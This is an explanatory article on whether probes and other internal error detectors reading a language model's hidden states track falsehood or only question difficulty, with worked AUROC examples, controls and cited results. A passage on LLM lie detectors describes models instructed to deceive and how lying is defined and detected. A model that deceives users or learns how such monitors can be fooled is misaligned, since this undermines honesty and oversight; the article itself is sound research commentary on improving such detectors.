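# Do Internal Error Detectors Measure Falsehood or Question Difficulty?

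## What is an internal error detector, and what might it be measuring?

An internal error detector is a classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to estimate whether the model's output is wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the wording of an answer does little to help readers spot errors. Researchers have built two kinds of detector. A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer is to be wrong or unsupported. A lie detector scores how likely a model is to be stating something that it represents internally as false. Both can do well on test data, but it is less clear why. False answers tend to come with hard questions, obscure subjects and low confidence, so a classifier can succeed by detecting any of these rather than falsehood itself.

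In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, an early statement of the idea, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that a classifier using a model's internal numbers could sort true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. They proposed running such a classifier alongside a chatbot to mark or delete statements it scored as false. What triggers those marks matters to a doctor or lawyer relying on them, because a detector of question difficulty would flag correct answers to hard questions and miss wrong answers to easy ones, which people are least likely to check. Such a detector could still help people decide when to look something up, but it could not help them choose between two answers to the same question.

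### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens. The list a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, one of the two models that Azaria and Mitchell examined, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, for a total of 131,072. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the latest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

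Nothing in this procedure requires a number that stands for "true". A probe is a way of finding out whether one can nevertheless read correctness off the hidden states. It is a small classifier, usually a linear one, and in its standard form it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

h is one hidden state, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the offset b is then added to that sum. The sigmoid maps this total to a value between 0 and 1: a total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses a probe of this type as its baseline and fits it by logistic regression while the language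 model stays frozen.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. It averages the hidden states for questions the model got right, does the same for questions it got wrong, and uses the difference between the two averages as w. With either method, w is a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score depends only on how far along that direction a hidden state lies. Both methods choose w to separate the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, so any property that differs between the two groups can contribute to it, whether or not that property is truth.

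### One question, start to finish

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, illustrate the procedure with the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The model writes a free-form reply that names Hartford and then describes the city. A grading step compares the reply with the reference answer, "Hartford", and labels it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. The researchers save the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They repeat this for many other questions, leaving out those the model refuses to answer, and fit the probe to the pairs of hidden states and labels. Then they use the probe to score answers to questions not used in the fitting.

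Mrykhin and Malykh used 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results with as few as 160.

The labels may be wrong, because "correct" here means only that a grader marked the answer correct. Some graders check for an exact match with the reference. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, read forty answers that such a check had marked wrong and found one that was essentially right. The problem is worse when a question has several right answers and the dataset lists only one. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give the example of Daniel Bernoulli, whose only listed field is physics. A model that answers "mathematics" is also right, but its answer would be labeled 0, and the probe would learn from that label.

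The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a test contains three correct answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If the detector gives the correct answer the safer score in five of them, its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off between "safe" and "suspect", and it ignores the absolute size of the scores, so a detector that rates every answer as probably wrong can still reach 1 if it rates the wrong ones as even more likely to be wrong. The two answers in a pair usually belong to different questions, so a detector that only measures difficulty can score well if the wrong answers tend to come from harder questions.

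### Before the answer, after it, and without labels

Researchers can take the hidden state either at the end of the question, before the model has produced a word, or at some point in the finished answer. Seo and colleagues call the first hallucination prediction and the second hallucination detection. The choice of token affects the score. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the tokens that carry the answer ("Hartford") and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. The probe at the end of the question therefore achieved about three quarters of the best probe's margin over chance (0.5), before the model had produced any answer that could be true or false.

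A score computed before the model answers cannot depend on which answer it gives. If the model answers the Connecticut question twice, once with "Hartford" and once with "New Haven", both answers get the same score. Such a detector can at most estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly, which is a measure of how difficult the question is for that model.

A probe that reads the finished answer can still use information from the question, because attention carries it forward. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, cut the attention links from the key words of a question to everything after them. The probe's prediction flipped for some answers and stayed the same for others. The answers with unchanged predictions were more often about little-known subjects. Neither result shows that the probe tracks truth. A detector of wrong answers should use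 the question, because "Hartford" is right only if the question was about Connecticut, but a detector of hard questions would use it too. A prediction that stays the same when the links are cut might be based on how plausible the answer sounds.

Some error detectors, unlike trained probes, need no labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 16 detection methods, includes several. The simplest use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. EigenScore measures how much the model's hidden states vary across repeated answers. The formulas behind these methods specify what is being measured, but it is unclear how well those measurements correlate with error. A trained probe has a different problem, because we know how well its output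 matches the labels but not which property it detects to produce that match.

A score can behave unexpectedly even when its formula is known. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested label-free scores computed from hidden states and attention. One of these, the Hidden Score, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics. Its AUROC fell far below 0.5 on incoherent answers, so it tended to rate them as less likely to be hallucinated than the normal answers used for comparison.

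### Seven possible targets

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey that counted 31 different frameworks for it. At least seven properties could explain a detector's score.

A false statement doesn't match the world, as in Azaria and Mitchell's example of a sentence that places the town of Tiztoutine in Niger, when it is in Morocco. A wrong answer doesn't give what the question asked for. The two usually coincide, but "New Haven is a city in Connecticut" is a true statement and a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Connecticut?" *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that studies judge incorrectness against real-world facts, a source or an instruction, and these standards can give different results.

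An answer is unsupported if it goes beyond the source. If a model summarises a news article and adds a date that the article never mentions, the date is unsupported even if it is correct. A probe trained to detect unsupported answers may instead learn the annotators' labelling habits. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained and tested its probes on different parts of the RAGTruth dataset, but points out that both parts follow the same annotation convention, so a good test score alone does not rule this out.

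A lie requires a mismatch between what the model states and what it represents as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition that an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". Because it is disputed whether models believe anything, the paper replaces belief with something measurable, the position that the model's default assistant persona states consistently over five samples when it has no incentive to lie. By that standard, a model asked to play a flat-earther is lying when it denies that the Earth is a globe, even though it is following instructions. A model that repeats a politician's wrong birth year from its training text is making an honest mistake rather than lying. If told to deceive, the same model might avoid the year it learned and give the correct one by accident, in which case it would be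 lying even though its statement was true.

Uncertainty concerns the spread of answers a model might give, so a lucky guess is uncertain even though it is true. Confident errors are also common. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked at wrong answers to questions that the models had shown they could answer. They found that 10% to 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and that many correct answers had low certainty.

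Difficulty is how likely a question is to be answered wrongly, either by people or by the model being tested. These can differ widely, since a model may easily recall an atomic number that few people remember. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares a difficulty detector to a teacher who predicts failure whenever the problem is hard. The teacher will often be right without looking at the student's work. Difficulty also differs from uncertainty, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still give a wrong one with high confidence.

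Unfamiliarity describes the subject of a question and is separate from the question's difficulty. Questions about a familiar company like Volvo can be hard. The English town of Hungerford is more obscure, but a model that had learned almost nothing about it could probably guess from the name which country it is in.

### Four cases

Separating falsity from difficulty requires cases where only one of them is present. The table uses two real questions with two answers each. "Hard" means hard for the model that answered.

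| Case | Question | Answer | A pure falsity detector | A pure difficulty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and right | What is the national animal of Greenland? (Llama-3.1-8B, plain prompt) | Polar bear | No warning | No warning |
| Easy and wrong | The same question (Llama-3.1-8B, reworded prompt) | Arctic fox | Warning | No warning |
| Hard and right | Which company is Volvo B58 produced by? (Gemma 2 9B) | Volvo | No warning | Warning |
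| Hard and wrong | The same question (Gemma 2 9B) | BMW | Warning | Warning |

The Greenland question comes from *HACK*, where Simhi and colleagues counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in all six attempts. Llama-3.1-8B met that standard, answering "polar bear" each time. When the researchers added an instruction to be truthful and accurate before the question, the model switched to "Arctic fox". The Volvo question comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, so it would give the right answer about once in eighty tries.

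The two detectors behave identically in the first and last rows, so only the "easy and wrong" and "hard and right" cases can tell them apart. These cases are scarce in ordinary test data. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.0% of questions correctly on all six attempts and 30.6% on none, which leaves 3.4% in between. Rewording the prompt produced wrong answers to roughly 5% to 6% of the questions that the model had been able to answer. Researchers who need these cases have to search for them or sample more widely. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question at a setting that allows more variety, and a substantial share of their questions then had both right and wrong answers.

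Someone could reasonably object that the rewording made the Arctic fox question hard, since the question was easy under the plain prompt but the model's preferred answer was wrong under the reworded one. A detector sensitive to the exact prompt might then issue a warning without tracking whether the answer is false. The Volvo pair avoids this objection because both answers follow the same prompt.

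Gekhman and colleagues also trained a linear probe on hidden states taken after the answer. For the Volvo question, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, while the highest of the four wrong candidates got 0.065 and "BMW" got 0.024. In pairwise comparisons, every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one. But no score reached 0.5, so a user who set the cut-off there would see a warning on all six answers, including the two correct ones.

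## How can a detector that knows only difficulty score well, and what tests expose it?

A detector can reach an AUROC above 0.8 without using any information about the answers it scores, if the test includes some questions that are easy for the model and some that are hard. An invented example with round numbers shows how.

### An example with two halves

Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model answers each of them once. It has a 90% chance of answering each of the 100 easy questions correctly, and a 30% chance for each of the 100 hard ones. The expected results are:

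| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90 | 10 |
| Hard half | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

The detector gives every answer in the easy half a risk score of 0.1 and every answer in the hard half a score of 0.7. It ignores the answer itself, so it would give "Volvo" and "BMW" the same score.

Pairing each of the 120 correct answers with each of the 80 wrong ones makes 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 of them (90 × 70), the correct answer comes from the easy half and the wrong one from the hard half, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 300 pairs (30 × 10), the correct answer comes from the hard half and the wrong one from the easy half, so the detector ranks them wrongly. In the other 3,000 pairs, both answers come from the same half, so their scores tie. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, which gives (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.8125.

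At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags every answer in the hard half. It catches 70 of the 80 errors, or 87.5%, and falsely flags 30 of the 120 correct answers, or 25%. Those figures look respectable, even though the detector cannot rank two answers to equally difficult questions.

The AUROC of such a detector depends on how far apart the halves are. If the halves are equal in size and the model's success rates are e and h, it is

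0.5 + (e − h) / (2(e + h)(2 − e − h)).

Success rates of 70% on easier questions and 50% on harder ones give an AUROC of about 0.60, while 95% and 5% give 0.95. Real datasets can be more extreme. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered nearly every question correctly on all six attempts or wrongly on all six, so a detector that sorted the questions into those two groups would have an AUROC close to 1.

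### Splitting the pooled score

An AUROC computed over all the answers in a test is a pooled AUROC. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove a general rule for splitting it. For any division of the data into groups,

pooled AUROC = sum over all i and j of w(i, j) × AUROC(i, j).

AUROC(i, j) is the chance that a correct answer from group i ranks as safer than a wrong answer from group j, and w(i, j) is the share of all correct-wrong pairs with this combination of groups. Each pair belongs to exactly one combination, so we can prove the formula by adding up the successes one combination at a time.

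In the example, pairs within a half make up 3,000 / 9,600 = 0.3125 of the total. Pairs across the halves that the detector ranks correctly make up 6,300 / 9,600 = 0.6563. So

pooled AUROC = 0.3125 × (AUROC within halves) + 0.6563.

With 0.5 inside the brackets, this gives 0.8125 again. If a better detector also picks up something about the answers themselves, the AUROC within halves might rise to 0.74 while the ranking across halves stays the same. The pooled AUROC would then rise only to about 0.89, so a large improvement in telling correct answers from wrong ones at equal difficulty would add less than 0.08 to the published figure.

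Pooled AUROC can rank the worse detector first. Suppose a detector responds only to correctness and has an AUROC of 0.74 for every combination of halves. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.74, so it would rank below the detector that ignores the answers. Only a perfect pooled score avoids this ambiguity. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical machine learning, points out that a pooled AUROC of 1 requires an AUROC of 1 within every group and across every pair of groups.

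### What such a detector is good for

A system that declines to answer the hard half raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%, although it also gives up 30 correct answers.

The detector can't help choose among five answers the model gives to the same hard question, because all five get a score of 0.7. Picking one at random gives a correct answer 30% of the time. A perfect falsity detector would identify a correct answer whenever the five included one, which happens 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time.

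Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every easy answer 0.95 and every hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, because the scores match the success rates, but it cannot distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. They also compared four ways of getting a confidence score from a model's outputs, using each to weight a vote among ten sampled answers. The best-calibrated method needed 10% fewer samples than plain majority voting needed to reach the same accuracy, while the method that best ranked answers to the same question needed 46% fewer.

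### Scores computed before the answer

Any detector that reads the hidden state at the end of the question has this limitation. Let h(q) be that state for question q, fixed before the model answers, and f(h(q)) the detector's score. If a is a correct answer to q and b is a wrong one, then

score(a) = f(h(q)) = score(b).

Every pair of answers to the same question therefore ties. Each tie counts as half, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. This holds for any f, so a larger probe, a different layer or more training data would not help.

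The result extends to semantic entropy, EigenScore and other methods that produce one score per question. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, left these methods out of their within-question results because their formula counts a tie as half, which gives such methods 50% by construction. Gekhman and colleagues and Taubenfeld and colleagues give formulas for the same kind of comparison that count only pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher. Taken literally, those formulas would give these methods 0% instead of 50%, so the treatment of ties matters when comparing figures from different papers.

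An exception is possible in principle when a system always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling. The question then determines the whole answer, because the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question determines the first token and the model's computations on the question determine the rest. A probe could therefore detect that the answer will be false before the model writes it. A within-question comparison couldn't confirm this, because each question has only one answer and so there is no pair to rank. Measuring difficulty by the model's own failure rate wouldn't help either, because that rate is either 0 or 1 for each question, which makes difficulty the same as error. Researchers would need another measure of difficulty, such as how often people get the question wrong or how often the model does when it samples.

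### Eight controls

Several controls test whether a detector depends on difficulty. The table shows what each would reveal about the two-halves detector, assuming the baselines can predict from the text which half a question is in.

| Control | Procedure | Result for the two-halves detector | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | Predict the model's errors from the question text and compare | No better than the baseline | Signs of difficulty that the baseline misses |
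| Difficulty added to the baseline | Add measured difficulty to the baseline, then add the detector's score | The score adds nothing | Mistakes in measuring difficulty |
| Text-only baseline | Predict errors from the text of the question and answer | No better than the baseline | Confidence and anything else that only the hidden states reveal |
| Within-question comparison | Rank correct and wrong answers to the same question | AUROC of 0.5 | Length, plausibility and confidence, which differ between answers |
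| Matching or stratifying | Compare answers to questions of similar difficulty | AUROC of 0.5 | Differences in difficulty within a group |
| Counterfactual dataset | Test only wrong answers to easy questions and correct answers to hard ones | AUROC of 0 | Confounds that the dataset does not set against truth |
| Splitting by question | Keep all answers to a question in either the training data or the test data | AUROC still 0.8125 | Difficulty itself |
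| Control task | Train the same kind of probe on altered labels | Depends on how the labels change | Any property that the altered labels do not preserve |

### Comparing with a baseline

Seo and colleagues built their question-only baseline from sBERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, would answer correctly. They then subtracted the classifier's score from the score of a probe on LLaMA's hidden states, and attributed the difference to information in those states about LLaMA's own knowledge.

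This subtraction assumes that sBERT picks up the subject and type of a question about as well as LLaMA does, and that sBERT knows so little that what it doesn't know gives no information about what LLaMA doesn't know. If sBERT misses a sign of difficulty, such as an obscure name, the subtraction counts that sign's effect as LLaMA's self-knowledge. The method also wrongly assumes that the two contributions to AUROC add up. In the example, the improved detector's AUROC of 0.89 is about 0.08 above the question-only score of 0.81, although its AUROC within halves rose by 0.24. For a detector that responds only to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.74, subtracting 0.81 would leave a negative remainder.

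Adding the detector's score to the baseline avoids part of this problem. One way to do this is to fit a logistic regression that predicts errors from difficulty, fit another that also includes the detector's score, and compare the two on new questions. This would measure what the 0.74 detector adds to the baseline, even though it does worse than the baseline by itself.

The weak point is the measurement of difficulty. Suppose researchers estimate it from five attempts per question. A question with a true success rate of 40% has a 23% chance of yielding exactly three correct answers, and a question with a true rate of 80% has a 20% chance. If both do, the baseline treats them as equally difficult. A detector that could tell them apart would improve the predictions and appear to measure something beyond difficulty, when it was only measuring difficulty more precisely. Using human error rates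 instead has a different flaw, because questions that are hard for people may be easy for the model.

A text-only baseline can also pick up the length and style of an answer. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of how benchmark construction affects hallucination detectors, applies one to every result with an AUROC above 0.85. It treats the result as a possible artefact if the detector scores within 0.05 of the baseline. But a small gap doesn't prove that the detector relies on superficial features, because the text model may have learned some facts. For example, if it has learned that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, it can classify "New Haven" as wrong.

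*PARALLAX* also resamples the test set 1,000 times to see whether the AUROC is stable, and shuffles the test labels 30 times to check that the average AUROC falls to about 0.5. Neither check would expose a difficulty detector. Its AUROC would be stable in a large enough test, and randomly shuffled labels give an expected AUROC of 0.5 whatever scores a detector assigns.

### Holding difficulty fixed

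A within-question comparison is the cleanest way to remove difficulty, but it uses only questions with both correct and wrong answers. This excludes questions that the model always or never gets right, which are the majority on many datasets. Gekhman and colleagues kept questions that the model never got right by manually adding the reference answer whenever it did not appear in 1,000 samples, which happened for 64% of questions on average. The test then covers more questions, but it compares an answer from the dataset with answers that the model wrote, and a detector might respond to that difference.

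Studies also weight questions differently. Sharma and colleagues pool the pairs from all questions. With ten answers per question, a question with five correct and five wrong answers contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine correct and one wrong contributes nine, so their figure depends most on questions of medium difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues compute a score for each question and then average the scores, which gives all questions equal weight.

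Stratifying is a looser version of the same idea. Researchers sort the questions into bands of similar difficulty, compute the AUROC in each band and average the results. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) applies this method to classifiers that predict demographic information from tissue samples, grouping cases by diagnosis instead of difficulty. It weights each group by its number of cases and reports how much of the pooled above-chance performance disappears. Stratifying by difficulty would lower the two-halves detector's AUROC from 0.8125 to 0.5, removing all of its above-chance performance.

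The difficulty bands have to be narrow. Suppose the easy half, with its average success rate of 90%, consists of 50 questions that the model always gets right and 50 that it gets right 80% of the time. A detector that only tells these two groups apart still has an AUROC of 0.78 within the easy half, without using the answers. A within-question comparison avoids this because each question is its own band.

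Matching selects answers so that the correct and wrong ones have the same mix of difficulty. In the example, researchers could keep 10 correct and 10 wrong answers from the easy half and 30 of each from the hard half. The two-halves detector would then score 0.5, but they would have discarded 120 of the 200 answers.

A counterfactual dataset reverses the usual relationship between difficulty and error. If the test contains only the 10 wrong answers from the easy half and the 30 correct answers from the hard half, the two-halves detector ranks every pair incorrectly and its AUROC is 0. A perfect falsity detector scores 1. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a detector that responds to both truth and difficulty could get it, as could one that responds to neither.

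*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* tests detectors on factual errors and, separately, on answers that are underconfident, irrelevant, incoherent or incomplete. Matrix Entropy, a label-free score computed from hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe mathematical errors, but it was also nearly perfect at detecting incoherent answers. Its high AUROC on errors therefore doesn't show that it responds specifically to error. Because the design changes one property at a time, it can show that a detector responds to both incoherence and error, but not which has the stronger effect when a wrong answer is coherent and a correct one is incoherent.

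### Splitting the data by question

When a dataset has several answers to each question, a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. Sharma and colleagues used ten answers per question and a 75/25 split. If they had assigned each answer separately, the probability of a question appearing in both sets would have been 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%. A detector can then match a test question to one from training and reuse the model's error rate on it.

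To measure the effect, they trained the same detectors with both kinds of split. Splitting by answer raised the pooled AUROC in every case, by under one point to more than 13. HARP, a probe on the last layer's hidden states, gained the most, rising from 67.7% to 81.0% on a dataset of search-engine questions. Its published code splits the data by answer.

Splitting by question stops a detector from memorising the difficulty of individual questions, but it can still learn signs of difficulty that carry over to new ones. If the model is weak on history, the detector can learn to flag history questions it has never seen. Seo and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter split, with training and test questions from different subjects.

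### Control tasks

Control tasks come from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them off the hidden states or learns the task itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one each time the word appeared, and trained the probe on these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

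A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real labels, 97.3%, but it could memorise far more of the random ones and scored 92.8% on them, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

Other researchers have criticised the control task's design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language, because it gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random labels, which made the probe look unselective and contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control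 task must come from the probe alone.

A more basic problem is that an error detector that tracks only difficulty can still have high selectivity. Random labels test only for memorisation, whereas difficulty is a real pattern that carries over to new questions. Suppose researchers give each question in the two-halves example a random label and split the data by question. The training labels give no information about the test labels, so the control probe scores 0.5, while the difficulty detector still scores 0.8125 on the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the model's representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but here the detector has high selectivity without detecting falsehood.

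Another control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which copied states would lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test this, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 with the real labels and 0.55 with the shuffled ones, so position explained little of the result.

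The same design would work with difficulty in place of position. In the two-halves example, researchers would shuffle the "correct" and "wrong" labels within each half and train a new probe. The halves would keep their error rates of 10% and 70%, so a probe that detected only which half a question was in would score 0.8125 on both the real and the shuffled labels, and its selectivity would be zero. The control needs an accurate measure of difficulty, and it doesn't separate falsity from answer length or confidence, because shuffling also breaks the labels' link to those properties.

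## How much of an error can be predicted from the question alone?

On some datasets, the text of a question predicts a model's errors almost as well as the model's hidden states do. The clearest case is ParaRel, a collection of 25,133 short factual questions. Seo and colleagues used it to compare two ways of predicting LLaMA-3-8B's errors. A classifier given only the questions had an AUROC of 0.826, and a probe on LLaMA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.888, a difference of 0.062.

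### The Approximate Question-side Effect

The question-only classifier is the sBERT baseline described earlier. Seo and colleagues call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). The probe is a three-layer neural network that reads a hidden state before LLaMA answers. They attribute the probe's higher score to model-side information about what LLaMA knows, which they call "self-awareness".

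They then changed the datasets to weaken the cues in the questions. For ParaRel, they trained on 15 subjects and tested on 16 others. For Mintaka, a trivia dataset, they first removed yes/no questions and questions with numerical answers, then also used different subjects for training and testing. Explain, their own dataset, consists of prompts for longer descriptions of named subjects.

| Dataset | Question only | LLaMA's hidden states | Difference | Difference as a share of the room left |
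|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 30% |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, fewer question types | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 | 32% |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 29% |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 17% |

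The differences come from unrounded scores. The paper prints 0.085 for the original Mintaka, but its own AUROCs give 0.104.

On ParaRel's new subjects, the question-only classifier did only slightly better than chance. Most of its original score therefore seems to have come from recognising subjects that appeared in its training data, although the test questions also changed. The probe's score fell almost as much, from 0.888 to 0.703.

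Seo and colleagues noticed that the difference grows when errors are harder to predict from the question, and inferred that the probe then makes more use of model-side information. The difference doubles on ParaRel, but a detector that improves on a score of 0.826 can gain at most 0.174, while one that improves on 0.576 can gain up to 0.424. The last column divides each difference by the largest possible gain, and on this scale the difference hardly changes for ParaRel and Mintaka. On Explain, the difference shrank by more than half when the subjects were new, which contradicts the inference on either scale.

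### Cues in the question

The most important cue is the subject. LLaMA's success rates on ParaRel's individual subjects tended towards 0 or 1, so knowing the subject was often enough to guess the outcome. To show how relying on this cue can fail, Seo and colleagues describe a model that is weak on history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that has learned only to associate history with error would flag the model's correct answers about Lincoln as errors.

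The type of question also helps predict errors. On Mintaka, LLaMA got 72.8% of yes/no questions right but 40.1% of those with a numerical answer. Guessing gives the right answer to half of all yes/no questions, so a detector can gain accuracy by using the question's format.

Incomplete answer keys provide a third cue, as in the Daniel Bernoulli example. A classifier can learn to predict an error whenever a question is about someone's field of work. Another dataset, SimpleQuestions, includes a question that asks for "a TV action show" and lists *Genji Tsushin Agedama* as the answer. A detector that flags such questions is predicting mistakes in the answer key, and its score would fall if someone corrected the key.

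In the extreme case, the label depends only on the question. The SelfAware dataset tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The label is the same for every model, regardless of what it has learned about mountains. The test therefore requires reading comprehension, but it doesn't require a model to assess its own knowledge.

Seo and colleagues expect question complexity to be a minor cue, because questions within one dataset tend to be about equally complex. But if difficulty means the model's chance of getting a question wrong, it could still be a major cue. A simple question is difficult in this sense when it comes from a subject the model never learned, so the subject cue is itself a measure of difficulty.

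### Do the two contributions add up?

The two-halves example showed that contributions to AUROC need not add up, although the subtraction assumes they do. The paper's other results show that they do not add up on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues also tested a detector that uses only LLaMA's confidence, which they measured by averaging the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the answer. They treat this score as mostly model-side information, reasoning that a single number can hold little detail about the question.

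On ParaRel, the confidence detector had an AUROC of 0.710, which is 0.210 above chance. The question-only classifier was 0.326 above chance. If the gains added up, a detector with access to both would reach

0.5 + 0.326 + 0.210 = 1.036,

which is above the maximum of 1. When the researchers gave a detector both the confidence scores and the hidden states, it reached 0.888.

The likely reason is that the two sources overlap. If LLaMA is weak on a subject, its confidence may drop, and the question text also reveals the subject. The confidence detector's AUROC fell to 0.595 on ParaRel's new subjects, which suggests that part of its original score came from differences between subjects. Subtraction assigns everything the two sources share to the question. The 0.062 on ParaRel therefore measures only what the hidden states add beyond the question-only classifier. The hidden states could contain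 much more information about LLaMA's own knowledge.

Calling the sBERT score "question-side" is also a problem. sBERT itself has no information about LLaMA, but the classifier on top of it was trained on which questions LLaMA got right. It could learn that LLaMA is bad at history, which is a fact about LLaMA and might not be true of another model. "Specific to the model" can thus refer to which subjects a model is weak on or to whether it knows a particular fact. A question-only classifier can learn a model's weak subjects from past results. But only information about whether the model knows the particular fact would help with the Lincoln questions, and that is much harder to infer from the text.

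### Moving to new datasets

If a classifier has memorised a model's weak subjects in one dataset, it should do worse on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the question-only baseline, they used an OpenAI text encoder to turn each question into 3,072 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to each model's errors. They trained this baseline and their probe on TriviaQA, then tested both on TriviaQA and five other datasets without retraining.

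| Test dataset | Question only, AUROC | Hidden states, AUROC | Models for which hidden states did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.759–0.852 | 0.734–0.826 | 1 of 6 |
| Notable People (birth years) | 0.583–0.723 | 0.680–0.825 | 6 of 6 |
| Cities (which country?) | 0.663–0.710 | 0.732–0.880 | 6 of 6 |
| Medals (Olympic winners) | 0.568–0.638 | 0.586–0.770 | 5 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.337–0.528 | 0.782–0.858 | 6 of 6 |
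| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.558–0.598 | 0.499–0.601 | 2 of 6 |

On TriviaQA, a linear baseline using only the question text predicted errors better than the probe for every model except the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. A more flexible baseline, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six models. On new factual datasets, the probe beat the linear baseline by 0.057 to 0.125 AUROC on Notable People and 0.069 to 0.216 on Cities. The paper's text gives a lead of 10 to 22 points on Notable People, but the AUROCs in its results table don't support a lead that large.

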